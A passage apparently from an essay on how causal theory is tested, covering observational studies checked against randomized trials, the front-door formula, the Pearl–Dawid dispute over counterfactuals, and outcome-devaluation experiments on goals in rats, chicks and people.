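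Agreement improved when the emulation followed the trial closely. Wang and colleagues counted an emulation as close if, among other things, the records captured the outcome reasonably well and the trial had not started treatment in hospital, since claims data do not show individual drugs given there. Trial and emulation results had a correlation of 0.83 across the 62 close pairs. In the RCT-DUPLICATE data, Heyard and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to three features: treatment that began in hospital, patients who had to stop an existing drug on entering the trial, and drugs that took a long time to work. In these cases, the emulation and the trial measured somewhat different things.

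Nearly all of this evidence has a weakness. When the trial's result is already public, investigators have a reason to recheck their analysis only if it disagrees with the trial. A registered protocol limits their freedom to change the analysis, but only 17 of the 49 studies in the 2026 review had publicly registered one. Scores for closeness have some of the same problem, because the people who assign them can see whether the pair agreed.

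Studies of advertising give less encouraging results, with far larger samples. Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer compared 663 randomized advertising experiments at Facebook with estimates made without randomization. They could adjust for more than 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes early in the path to a purchase, such as viewing a product's page, the median increase was 29% in the experiments and 83% under the better of their two statistical methods. The platform's software decides who sees an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, so the people who see one would have been unusually likely to act anyway, and the adjustment did not fully correct for this.

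### A front-door estimate and its trial

Most of these comparisons test only the simplest use of a causal graph, in which investigators assume they have measured every important confounder and adjust for them. Statisticians made such adjustments long before anyone used graphs to justify them. The front-door formula is a better test of what Pearl's theory adds, because it predicts the result of a trial even when a confounder is unmeasured.

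Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin tested the formula on another American job-training program, run under the Job Training Partnership Act. Glynn and Kashin (2018), in *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding*, work out how wrong the formula goes when its assumptions fail, and use the program as an illustration. A companion paper, by Glynn and Kashin, in *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, gives the comparison in more detail. The treatment is signing up for the program, the intermediate step is showing up for it, and the outcome is earnings over 18 months. Of the men who signed up, 42.7% never enrolled. Nobody could enroll without signing up, and in that case the front-door formula reduces to a simple product:

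effect of signing up = share who showed up × (average earnings of those who showed up − average earnings of those who did not).

Suppose, using invented figures, that men who showed up earned $13,000 and those who didn't show up earned $11,000. The estimate would be 0.573 × $2,000, or about $1,150. The calculation needs no data on people who never applied, whereas LaLonde's method depended entirely on finding such people and making them comparable.

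Men who show up for training are probably more disciplined than men who do not, and discipline also helps them earn. The front-door conditions forbid this kind of hidden common cause of the intermediate step and the outcome. Glynn and Kashin acknowledged that the assumptions "will not hold for job training programs". They expected the estimate to be too high, and it was, though it fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. They then corrected it by subtracting the earnings gap between the two groups before the program. In the invented example, if men who showed up had already been earning $500 more, the estimate would drop to 0.573 × $1,500, or about $860. The real correction brought the estimate slightly closer to the trial's.

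For men who were or had been married, Glynn and Kashin also compared the front-door estimate with ordinary adjustment, which used eligible men who had not signed up. The front-door estimate had the smaller error with every set of background variables they tried. Ordinary adjustment for combinations of age, race and location gave estimates that were too low, and adding earlier earnings made them too high.

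This near agreement should not count as a confirmed prediction of the front-door formula, because Glynn and Kashin themselves said the graph was false, and the error just happened to be small. The sign of the error is more informative, because under the theory this particular missing arrow should push the estimate upward, and the estimate was above the trial's whichever variables they included. This is still a weaker success than a forecast, because the trial's results were already known.

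### What a mismatch refutes

Pearl's rules for deriving such formulas are theorems, so no experiment can refute them. When an estimate disagrees with a trial, something else must be the cause, and it helps to consider the possible causes separately.

Take a study like LaLonde's, which adjusts for a set of background traits X. Let W = 1 for people in the program and W = 0 for people outside it, and let Y be earnings. The study is trying to calculate

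adjusted difference = E[Y | W = 1] − E{ E[Y | W = 0, X] | W = 1 }.

In words, one takes the average earnings of the trainees. For each trainee one looks up the average earnings of untrained people with the same traits, averages these figures, and subtracts. The gap between the study and the trial then splits exactly into parts:

estimate − trial result = (estimate − adjusted difference) + (adjusted difference − true effect) + (true effect − trial result).

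The first bracket is the statistical error from having too few people or from using a regression that fits a straight line to a curved relationship. The second is zero if the graph is right, meaning that X blocks every back-door path between the program and earnings. The last bracket covers chance differences within the trial, participants who drop out, and cases where the trial had different participants or a slightly different treatment.

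The studies above differ in which bracket they can isolate. Shadish and colleagues designed their study so that the last bracket would contain little except chance. They criticize earlier comparisons for being a "joint test" of several things, such as the adjustment and the handling of missing data. Imbens and Xu's trimming addresses the first bracket. When nine quite different methods give similar answers, the choice of method is no longer a good explanation for a wrong result, and unmeasured traits become a more likely one. The work on drug trials suggests that much of the disagreement there belongs in the last bracket.

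A single comparison of averages can also miss errors that cancel out, as it did with LaLonde's trainees. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) surveys newer methods that automatically search for groups of patients in which a trial and an observational study give different results. It also cites work by Fawkes and colleagues on the limits of using a trial to falsify or validate observational findings.

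LaLonde blamed "specification errors", and the economists who argued over his data for the next forty years blamed the choice of sample, the statistical method or unmeasured traits. They had good reason, since each of these was visibly at fault in some cases. But because these other explanations were available, no single mismatch between randomized and non-randomized estimates was likely to count against the theory of causation itself. The theory assumes that an intervention leaves the other mechanisms alone, and even if that were false, a within-study comparison would show it only if everyone already agreed on the causal graph.

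The pattern across many comparisons is better evidence than any one of them. If the theory is right, nonrandomized estimates should agree more closely with randomized ones as investigators measure more of what drives people into treatment, and as the study copies the trial more closely. Among the students, adjusting for a rich set of measurements gave closer agreement than adjusting for a convenient one, and among the drug trials, close emulations agreed better than loose ones. It would have counted strongly against the theory if better measurement had made no difference, or if estimates from carefully built graphs had done no better than raw comparisons. The Facebook result is compatible with the theory, but only because there is an independent reason to think that the software's choices depended on things the researchers could not fully reconstruct.

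### Proteins, genes and a wind tunnel

Biologists and engineers can intervene on single parts of a system, so they can check each arrow in a causal graph. In these studies, an algorithm usually builds the graph by searching for the arrangement of arrows that best fits the data, and its assumptions may also be wrong.

In 2005 Karen Sachs and colleagues published such a graph for 11 signaling molecules inside human immune cells. They measured the molecules in thousands of single cells, many of them treated with chemicals that activated or blocked a particular molecule. Most of the arrows that the algorithm found matched links that biologists already knew, but one of the others ran from a protein called Erk to one called Akt. Erk's activity was also correlated with that of a third protein, PKA, which the graph showed as a cause of Erk and not an effect. The graph therefore implied that suppressing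 Erk would change Akt and leave PKA alone, although both were correlated with it. The team suppressed Erk and confirmed both predictions. This is a very clear example of a prediction about an intervention that the correlations alone did not supply, though it concerns a single arrow in a system that biologists had studied for decades.

In 2010, Marloes Maathuis and colleagues tried a harder problem, predicting what would happen in yeast if someone deleted a gene. They had 63 measurements of the activity of 5,361 genes in unaltered yeast. Many different causal graphs fit such data equally well, so their method calculates a gene's effect under each graph and keeps the smallest, because the true effect should be at least that large. They checked the predictions against 234 strains in which experimenters had deleted one gene. The largest predicted effects were far more likely to be real than random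 guesses, and the method did better than regression techniques that don't distinguish between observing a gene's activity and changing it. The method picked out promising genes but did not correctly describe the whole network.

CausalBench, a larger benchmark by Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues, uses data from experiments that switched off genes one at a time in more than 200,000 human cells. In theory, data from interventions should help an algorithm find the right graph, but in their tests, algorithms that used the interventions generally did no better than algorithms that only had data from undisturbed cells. Nobody knows the true network in those cells, so it is hard to say whether the algorithms, their assumptions or the scoring is to blame.

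Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann built two machines to remove uncertainty about the true causal graph, and described them in 2025. One is a small wind tunnel with computer-controlled fans and pressure sensors, and the other passes light through adjustable filters to a set of detectors. The physics of both is well understood, so researchers know the graph in advance, and a computer can repeatedly set the controls at random. If an algorithm gets the graph wrong, its failure can't be blamed on an unknown true graph. The machines also come closest to testing the theory's own assumption. If a formula applied to the right graph, with plenty of data, failed to predict the effect of changing a fan's speed, the theory would be hard to defend. Most engineers would be astonished by such a failure because of their long experience with machines, not because of Pearl's theory.

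### Did the checks win anyone over?

Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, argues that economists had mostly ignored causal graphs partly because people who worked on graphs had shown few convincing applications. He finds no substantive empirical example in three standard books on the subject, including Pearl's own, and writes that without such examples the toy models in this literature sometimes look like "a set of solutions in search of problems". He contrasts this with regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below some cutoff. Psychologists invented it in the early 1960s, and economists took it up in the 2000s after a number of striking examples.

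Imbens's main example is the front-door formula. Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie had suggested in *The Book of Why* that it might one day compete seriously with randomized trials. Imbens knew of no application in economics that explicitly relied on it, and he did not find Glynn and Kashin's credible, for the reason they gave themselves. He is especially critical of the example of smoking, tar and cancer. When Freedman criticized its assumptions, Pearl replied that he did not dispute the criticism in this case and would defer to cancer specialists about the graph. Imbens argues that if nobody who uses this favorite example will defend it, there are probably few good ones left to find. The hard part of a causal study is convincing an audience that certain arrows are absent, and drawing a graph does not accomplish that.

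Pearl defends graphs by arguing that the theory takes a graph from people who know the subject and derives what follows from it, so those experts are responsible if the graph is bad. Elias Bareinboim, a computer scientist who works on the theory, says the rival notation of potential outcomes is already hard to use in examples with three or four variables, and asks how anyone would use it with a hundred. The economist Jason Abaluck replied that nobody should trust a conclusion drawn from a hundred-variable graph. Economists have also tried to supply what Imbens asked for by applying the front-door formula to shared ride-hailing trips. A passenger who agrees to share a ride actually shares one only if someone nearby is going the same way at the same time, which is close to luck within a given place and time slot.

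Imbens seems right about economics, the explicit subject of his paper, but the protein and yeast studies are real applications, and both ended in an experiment. His comparison is also more favorable to his own side than LaLonde's data justify. Detailed examples made regression discontinuity popular, but an example can persuade a seminar audience without showing that the estimate matches a trial. When Imbens and Xu later tested the favored methods of adjustment against a trial, those methods mostly failed.

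There is little evidence that people accepted the formal theory of causation because it passed tests of this kind. Computer scientists took up causal graphs when the textbook examples were still toy problems, and many of them valued the theory because it answered questions they could not state clearly before. The comparisons with trials did change practice by influencing which studies people trust. Imbens and Xu credit LaLonde's paper, cited more than 3,000 times by May 2025, with a large influence on economists' demand for more believable evidence. But hardly anyone took it as a reason to change their mind about what a causal effect is.

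Both sides in these disputes, however, treated the randomized result as the benchmark in each comparison. When the survey estimates contradicted the job training trial, LaLonde, Dehejia and Wahba, and everyone who re-analyzed the data took the trial's estimate as the one to match. They accepted it without needing to settle their disagreements about which statistical method to use, how to choose the sample, and whether graphs help.

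## Causal claims that no trial can check

The economists who argued over LaLonde's data could always compare their estimates with a trial. But some causal questions could not be answered by any trial, however large or well run. We can construct such a question with just a coin.

### Two models that agree on every trial

Let X = 1 if a patient takes a pill and Y = 1 if the patient recovers. Let U be a fair coin, tossed once for each patient, that nobody sees. In the first model, Y = U, so recovery depends only on the coin. In the second model, Y = U for patients who don't take the pill and Y = 1 − U for patients who do.

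| | First model, no pill | First model, pill | Second model, no pill | Second model, pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | ill | ill | ill | recovers |
| U = 1 | recovers | recovers | recovers | ill |

The pill affects nobody in the first model. In the second it affects everybody, and it helps exactly as many people as it harms. A trial would find the same thing either way:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5.

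Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals, which he also calls seeing, doing and imagining. Association is what we can infer about recovery from seeing that someone took the pill. If patients' choices have nothing to do with the coin, we can infer nothing in either model. Intervention is what happens to recovery when someone hands out the pill. In both models, this doesn't change the average recovery rate. The models differ only on counterfactuals. Suppose Anna took the pill and recovered. The models give different answers about whether she would have recovered without it.

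Pearl answers such questions by using the evidence to work out U, then changing X, and then recalculating Y. In the first model, Anna's recovery means U = 1, so she would have recovered without the pill. In the second, it means U = 0, so she would have stayed ill. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, a 2007 paper by Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, explains that no experiment can reproduce her situation because the evidence includes taking the pill and the question requires not taking it.

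*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl 2019) gives the example of a player betting on a fair coin. Heads and tails each win half the time, so a trial that assigned guesses at random would find that the guess makes no difference. Yet a player who has just won can say, "Had I acted differently I would have lost." The game is the second model, with the guess in place of the pill. We know the player is right because we know the rules of the game, but we rarely know such rules in medicine. If a blood test for U were found, however, a trial could distinguish the two models by comparing patients with the same U.

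### When patients' choices give the answer away

A blood test is not always necessary, because people's choices can reveal something about U. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2021) imagine a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of both men and women survive with the drug and 21% without it. A survey then finds that 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. Among men, 70% of those who take it and 70% of those who avoid it survive. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

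Men who avoided the drug and lived make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. According to the trial, only 21% of men would live without the drug, so every man who chose it would have died without it. Men who chose the drug and lived make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. That is also the share who live when everyone gets the drug, so every man who avoided it would have died if he had taken it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The same reasoning shows that it saves 28% of women and kills none. The trial alone shows only that the drug saves between 28% and 49% of men.

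Mueller and Pearl picked numbers that yield an exact answer, but real data would usually leave a range. They also assume that the survey and the trial cover the same population and that a person responds to the drug the same way in both. In the coin models, where choices are unrelated to U, adding a survey to the trial would not help, and the share of patients whom the pill helps could still be anything from zero to a half.

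### Dawid's objection and Pearl's defense

In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2000) argued that researchers should stop relying on such quantities, because nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check the assumptions made about it, even though conclusions may depend on them. He distinguished asking whether aspirin will help a headache from asking whether aspirin was the reason a headache went away. The first question concerns the effects of a cause, and comparing people who did and did not get aspirin answers it. The second concerns the cause of an effect, and it is Anna's question. Dawid also held that when no observation can distinguish two models, they should lead to the same conclusions. The coin models break this rule because they lead to different conclusions about Anna.

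Dawid instead treats taking aspirin as a decision between two probability distributions, one for each choice. His *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) describes causal questions as relations between regimes, meaning conditions under which someone could in principle gather data. In an observational regime people choose their own treatment, and in an interventional regime someone assigns it. "No confounding" then means that people who got the treatment fare the same in both regimes. For the pill that works through the blood, there is confounding, because 74% of those who chose it recovered, while 59% of people would recover if assigned it. Dawid's approach never refers to what would have happened to the same person under the other choice, and a trial could in principle check everything the approach asserts about interventions.

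Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that counterfactuals are no stranger than physical laws. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at some other current. Nobody can pass two currents through the resistor at the same moment, but physicists can still test the law by trying the second current later, because the resistor has not changed.

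Pearl proposed the same for aspirin. He reads the second question as whether a person whom aspirin once helped will benefit from it again, so investigators could follow people through many headaches, assuming the people do not change. This would work for the coin models if U is a lasting trait, because someone who alternates between pill and no pill would always have the same result in the first model and alternating results in the second. If the coin is tossed afresh for every headache, both models produce a random series. Repeated trials can therefore show how Anna responds to aspirin, if her response is stable, but they can't show what cured her headache last Tuesday.

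Pearl's other main argument is a dilemma. If conclusions about counterfactuals have no practical consequences, it is harmless for them to depend on untestable assumptions. If they do have consequences, those make the assumptions testable. The second half does not follow. In tort law, as Pearl notes elsewhere, a defendant should pay if the damage would probably not have happened but for the defendant's action. A court that gets this wrong takes money from the wrong person, which is a practical consequence, but later events may never reveal the mistake.

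Pearl has a stronger case when he says that tests can refute some counterfactual assumptions, such as monotonicity, the assumption that a treatment harms nobody. Mueller and Pearl's invented data on men refute it, although no data could refute it in the coin models. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), a paper on choosing what to measure next, lists six candidates. It classes five as trials that someone could run and the sixth, the share of people whom a treatment would harm, as an assumption.

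He also argued that a theory may contain untestable parts as long as it leads to testable results. Babylonian astronomers predicted the sky better than the Greeks did, he wrote, but Eratosthenes, a Greek with a speculative picture of the world, measured the size of the earth. This seems right as a description of how science works, and it is compatible with Dawid's point that the untestable parts should be labeled. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) labels them by splitting a causal model into constraints on interventions, which are typically testable, and a choice about counterfactuals, which it calls "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". An analyst can change that choice without changing the constraints.

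### Direct effects that span two worlds

Researchers who would never ask what would have happened to a particular person still use counterfactuals when they ask how a treatment works. Suppose a pill raises the level of a substance in the blood and may also act in other ways. Its natural direct effect is the change in recovery if people took the pill but kept the blood level they would have had without it. Nobody is ever in that situation, because it combines what happens with the pill and what happens without it. Pearl showed in 2001 how to calculate the effect from trial data under certain assumptions. One is that a person's blood level without the pill carries no information about how that person would respond, on the pill, to a high or low level. James Robins and the statistician Thomas Richardson objected that no experiment could test such an assumption.

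Another pair of models illustrates their claim. In both, nobody recovers without the pill. One coin decides whether a person's blood level is high or low without the pill, and a second coin decides it with the pill. People on the pill recover only if their blood level is the one that suits them. In the first model, a third coin decides which level suits a person. In the second, it is the level they would have had without the pill.

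Suppose investigators assign the pill, the blood level, or both. Under either model, nobody recovers without the pill, and half of the people on it recover at each blood level. Pearl's formula averages these results and gives a natural direct effect of 0.5, which is correct for the first model. In the second, everyone would recover if they took the pill but kept the blood level they have without it, so the effect is 1. Pearl could answer that the second model has a hidden common cause of blood level and recovery, which his conditions exclude. But no randomized trial of the pill and the blood level would reveal that common cause. Measuring people's blood before they take the pill might reveal it, if their level without the pill stays the same from week to week.

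### Experiments that reach some counterfactuals

Some experiments can go beyond the second level, though most specialists long assumed that none could. In 2015 Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl described how. An experimenter can ask people what they would choose, record the answer, and then assign the treatment at random anyway. The results for people who wanted the pill but were assigned to go without it show a counterfactual: how people who would naturally have taken the pill fare without it.

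With Mueller and Pearl's drug, such an experiment would directly show the effects on men who want the drug and men who do not. Among men who want it, 70% would survive with it and none without it. Among men who do not want it, the figures would be reversed. When there are only two treatments, a survey and an ordinary trial together give the same figures, but only if people behave alike in both. The new design does not need that assumption.

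Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, worked out how far such experiments can go. In one of their examples, auditors suspect that software that issues speeding tickets from traffic cameras penalizes red cars for their color. Color might also affect speed, because other drivers react to a red car, so the auditors want to isolate the direct effect. They film a blue car and change its color to red in the footage before the software processes it. The software then processes footage of a red car moving at the speed of a blue one, which is the mixture of two worlds that the natural direct effect requires. This works because the software gets its information about color only from the pixels. It is hard to imagine doing the same with a pill, which reaches the blood and every other organ together.

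Their general rule assumes that a person, or any other unit, can go through each causal mechanism only once. To find out whether an experiment could sample a combination of outcomes, one lists those outcomes and everything that influences them. If the same variable appears in the list under two different conditions, no experiment can produce the combination. Otherwise an experiment can, if the experimenter can separately vary what each part of the system receives. No experiment can produce the same person's outcomes with and without a treatment, because the outcome itself appears twice. The same is true of Anna's question, which combines her actual recovery with her recovery without the pill.

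Raghavan and Bareinboim say that their analysis counters the criticism that counterfactuals are untestable. It does for some counterfactuals, but for pairs of outcomes in one person, it proves Dawid's complaint. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), they add that if no experiment could sample a quantity even in principle, no formula can calculate it exactly from data that experiments could supply without further assumptions about the form of the mechanisms. Better experiments can still narrow the range of possible values.

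Their results also assume that the causal graph is right. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim describe how models with stronger assumptions let researchers answer more questions but are harder to falsify. They add two levels between intervention and counterfactual, for quantities that an experimenter can access by randomizing what particular parts of a system receive.

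### Causes that nobody can assign

A trial also needs a treatment that someone can assign. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland defended the motto "no causation without manipulation", which implies that a person's sex or race is an attribute and not a cause. Obesity is a less obvious case. In 2008 the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the question of how many deaths obesity causes is too vague, because there are many ways to change a person's weight. Diet, exercise and surgery might produce the same weight but different death rates, so an investigator has to say which one the question is about.

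Pearl disagrees, and his theory defines do(x) for every variable in a model, whether or not anyone can control it. *Sufficient Causes* gives the example of a fire that starts after someone strikes a match. Nobody could practically have removed the oxygen from the house, but the model treats oxygen and match alike and gives the probability that each would have been sufficient for a fire. Pearl calls the view that such quantities are ill-defined "untenable", because it would rule out asking what caused the fire. He concedes that knowing the effect of such a variable may not lead to a policy of changing it, but thinks the knowledge still helps to evaluate policies that work through that variable.

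Trials can indirectly check the claim that obesity itself shortens life. If it does, and if diet and surgery affect survival only through weight, then trials of the two should find the same benefit for the same weight loss. They could find different benefits, but surgery has risks of its own and diets change more than weight, so a defender of the claim could easily explain the difference. This check is therefore much weaker than a trial of clofibrate.

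Researchers can sometimes replace a cause they cannot assign with something they can. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan could not assign race to job applicants, so in an experiment published in 2003 they varied the names on otherwise comparable résumés to change the race employers perceived. Raghavan and Bareinboim extend the idea to an imaginary college where one model screens applicants for admission and another for scholarships. The college can show the two models different names for the same applicant, but this works only if nothing else in the application reveals race. In simulations, nearly half of 1,000 pairs of models trained to satisfy fairness measures based on ordinary interventions still discriminated on the counterfactual measure, while those trained on the counterfactual measure almost always passed.

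### Taking a result somewhere else

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright criticized trials on different grounds in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018). They wrote that "any special status for RCTs is unwarranted". One reason is that chance can leave the groups in a single trial unbalanced. The pill that works through the blood raises recovery from 41% to 59%, but about one in ten trials with only 20 people in each group would find fewer recoveries with the pill than without it. Larger or repeated trials solve this problem.

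Their other reason is that a result may not hold for people outside the trial. Suppose a drug raises survival by 30 points in people under 60 and by 5 points in older people. In a trial where 80% of the patients are under 60, the average benefit is 25 points. In a town where only 20% of the patients are under 60, it is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points. The calculation for the town is right if age is the only relevant difference between its patients and those in the trial, but the trial cannot show whether it is.

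Pearl, in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, welcomed Deaton and Cartwright's attack but complained that they had ignored the formal theory of when such calculations are valid. He also wrote that the trial "earns its legitimacy by mimicking the do-operator, not the other way around". If trials had no other justification, they would be a poor test of his theory, but doctors already had good reasons to randomize in the 1940s. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who published Pearl's comment on her blog, answered that learning about causes in the people studied is extremely important even when it would be a mistake to extend the result to others.

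Unlike Anna's question, the prediction for the town can be tested in a trial, by enrolling people there. It belongs to the second level, and only practical reasons kept it out of the original trial. The formal theory could be shown to be wrong here, because a second trial might find a benefit of 20 points.

### Do specialists disagree most where trials stop?

Trials cannot settle several of the longest disputes about causation. Pearl answered Dawid in 2000, and in *Sufficient Causes* he was still complaining that many analysts do not accept his separation of interventions from counterfactuals. His examples were the whole potential outcomes framework and most work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. Pearl has also disagreed about mediation and obesity with people who share most of his mathematics. By contrast, when the trial of vitamin C contradicted the earlier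 study, both Rosenbaum and Pearl accepted the trial's result and argued only about what had gone wrong.

There is also evidence against the idea. Economists argued about LaLonde's data for forty years even though they had a trial's results. Deaton and Cartwright disputed how much trials should be trusted in general, including how much to trust a single trial about the people in it. Some questions that no trial has answered cause little dispute. Nobody doubts that the winner of a coin toss would have lost with the other guess, and scientists came to agree that smoking causes lung cancer without ever assigning people to smoke. These are only the famous cases, and nobody seems to have counted the disputes over claims that trials can check and those over claims that they can't.

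Trials do seem to change the kind of disagreement. LaLonde's successors disagreed about how to obtain a number but agreed on which number a good method should reproduce. Dawid and Pearl disagree about whether data could ever support an answer to the question, and nobody can describe a trial that would settle Anna's case. The smoking dispute is closer to the first kind, because Fisher and his opponents could both have described the trial that would settle it, though nobody could ethically run it.

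## Experiments on goals in animals and people

Animal psychologists widely use an experiment that tests whether an animal acts in order to bring about a result. It is the closest known counterpart to a randomized trial for testing goals. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food. Or food may have followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now sets off the movement, much as a driver may turn toward the office on a day off. The two explanations predict the same behavior as long as the food keeps coming, but different behavior once the rat stops wanting it.

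### Spoiling the reward

In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes a reward unattractive and then checks whether the behavior that used to earn it declines. Adams and Dickinson published the classic three-stage version in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981).

1. Training. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Devaluation. Away from the lever, some of the rats eat the pellets and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After several rounds they eat fewer pellets. Control rats get the pellets and the injections at separate times, so they do not learn to avoid the pellets in the same way.
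3. Test. The lever returns, but pressing it no longer produces any food.

The rats that had fallen ill after eating the pellets pressed less than the control rats.

The last stage omits food because a rat could otherwise learn during the test. Even a rat acting purely out of habit could press, taste a pellet it now disliked, and press less the next time. The rat has learned that pressing brings pellets and, separately, that pellets bring illness, but it has never pressed the lever and then received a pellet it disliked. To press less from the start, it has to combine the two facts.

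| | Rat that presses to get the food | Rat that presses out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Test without food | Presses less than controls from the start | Presses as much as controls |
| Test with the spoiled food | Presses less than controls from the start | Presses less after tasting some pellets |

Pressing fades in every rat when no food comes, so the comparison with the controls is what counts.

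Another experiment, contingency degradation, makes the action pointless while leaving the food attractive. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of goal-directed behavior, describes the usual procedure. After training, the same reward arrives whether or not the animal acts, and the animal then acts less. Suppose that food arrives in 20% of the ten-second periods in which a rat presses and in none of the others. Pressing raises the chance of food by 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. If the experimenter then also delivers food in 20% of the periods without a press, pressing raises the chance by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Food still follows pressing as often as before, so a habit that depends on that pairing should persist, but a rat that presses to get food no longer has a reason to press. The extra food could also reduce pressing by making the rat less hungry. Experimenters can control for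 this by training two actions for two different foods and delivering extra portions of only one.

### Belief and desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned the two experiments into criteria for when an animal's action should be explained by its mental states. The action must result rationally from a belief that it will cause an outcome and a desire for that outcome. Experimenters test for the belief by degrading the contingency between action and outcome, and for the desire by devaluing the outcome. Since the belief is causal, an animal with a goal must, on this account, know something about cause and effect.

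In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats given a drug that interferes with stored memories still responded to a change in the value of the food but seemed impaired in responding to a change in the contingency. The researchers suggested that these rats may have been approaching the food without relying on any knowledge of what their actions achieve. Such approach also weakens when the food loses its value, so a devaluation test alone can wrongly indicate that behavior is goal-directed.

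The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to the criteria. They argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, since a defender can always save it by revising some background assumption, and that the tests neglect how animals evolved and live. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) accepted the point about isolated hypotheses and gave an example of how their own test could mislead. An experimenter might make rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to change how much they value a sugar solution. If the rats' pressing didn't change, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that they were not pursuing the solution. Rats adjust their pressing only if they have previously consumed the solution while thirsty. A failed test can therefore mean either that the action has no goal or that the experimenter changed the wrong thing.

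Heyes and Dickinson were less willing to make concessions about evolution. People readily say that sunflowers want light, and Heyes and Dickinson thought that talk of animal minds would not be credible until someone specified when such talk is unacceptable. Natural selection makes behavior look sensible in an animal's usual surroundings whether or not the animal has beliefs about what it is doing. Experimenters can tell whether it has such beliefs only in situations where the usual relation between action and outcome no longer holds.

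### Chicks that chased their food away

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) placed each of 40 hungry young chicks in a straight runway with a food cup from which it had learned to eat. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction it moved. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick, and for the others, half as far.

If the cup starts at distance g and the chick walks a distance x toward it, the gap shrinks to g − x/2 in the half-speed condition, so the chick reaches the cup after walking 2g. In the double-speed condition the gap grows to g + x, so the chick can reach the cup only by walking a distance g away from it while the cup catches up.

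The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the cup. Those in the half-speed condition succeeded in 94% of trials when their whole visible surroundings moved with the cup and in 99% when the cup moved alone. In the double-speed condition, the figures were 22% and 35%. Some of these chicks ran so fast after the retreating cup that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger turned the motor off, all four groups succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the chicks were able to walk to food.

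Researchers test rats with levers instead of mazes partly because of this problem. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of the research, points out that an animal moving through space may just be approaching something associated with food, in which case its behavior doesn't depend on whether approaching gets it fed. Allen and Bekoff defended the chicks by suggesting that succeeding about 30% of the time could be enough to sustain a belief that approaching the cup leads to food. Heyes and Dickinson replied with records from a pigeon that lost its food whenever it pecked at a light. The pigeon eventually stopped pecking, but when the food came back, this made it start pecking again. If it had understood that pecking made it lose the food, it would have learned from its success not to peck.

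That reply concerns one pigeon, but some of Hershberger's chicks behaved similarly. When only the cup moved, every double-speed chick improved and then got worse. Hershberger thought they were torn between going to the cup and going to the shiny tape that marked where chick and cup would meet. One chick in the other double-speed group resolved this conflict by looking at the tape above the cup, sidestepping until the tape was in front of it, and lowering its head to eat. It failed in only 6 of its last 60 trials.

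Heyes and Dickinson did not dispute where Hershberger's chicks ran, but they drew nearly the opposite conclusion from his. They took the chicks' failure as a reason not to attribute their approach to a belief about how to get food. Hershberger took it as confirmation that organisms automatically carry out their intentions by reducing the difference between what they perceive and what they intend to perceive. On his account, the chick intended to see the cup loom larger, and the apparatus had reversed the effect of its efforts.

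### Habits that will not form

The best-known complication for outcome devaluation is Adams's 1982 finding, from the test itself, that rats with extended training kept pressing a lever for food they had learned to avoid because it had been paired with illness. Psychologists concluded that repetition gradually shifts control from a goal-directed system to a habit system, and the effects of damage to different parts of the rat brain seemed to confirm that there are two systems. On this view, a rat has a goal when it presses the lever in its first week of training but no longer has one some weeks later, even though the movement and the pellet are the same.

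Extensive training does not reliably make actions habitual, even in rats. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a 2019 review, notes that it failed to do so in many studies. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, a 2022 study, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it when they had just had some. One possible reason is that rats with a choice of actions seem to stay goal-directed, whereas the original demonstrations of habit gave them one lever and one food.

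Researchers expected people to form habits at least as readily as animals do. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 volunteers to press keys for snacks and then had them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack, but people with three days did not. This was still the only published demonstration of its kind in 2018, when de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by training them longer, in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

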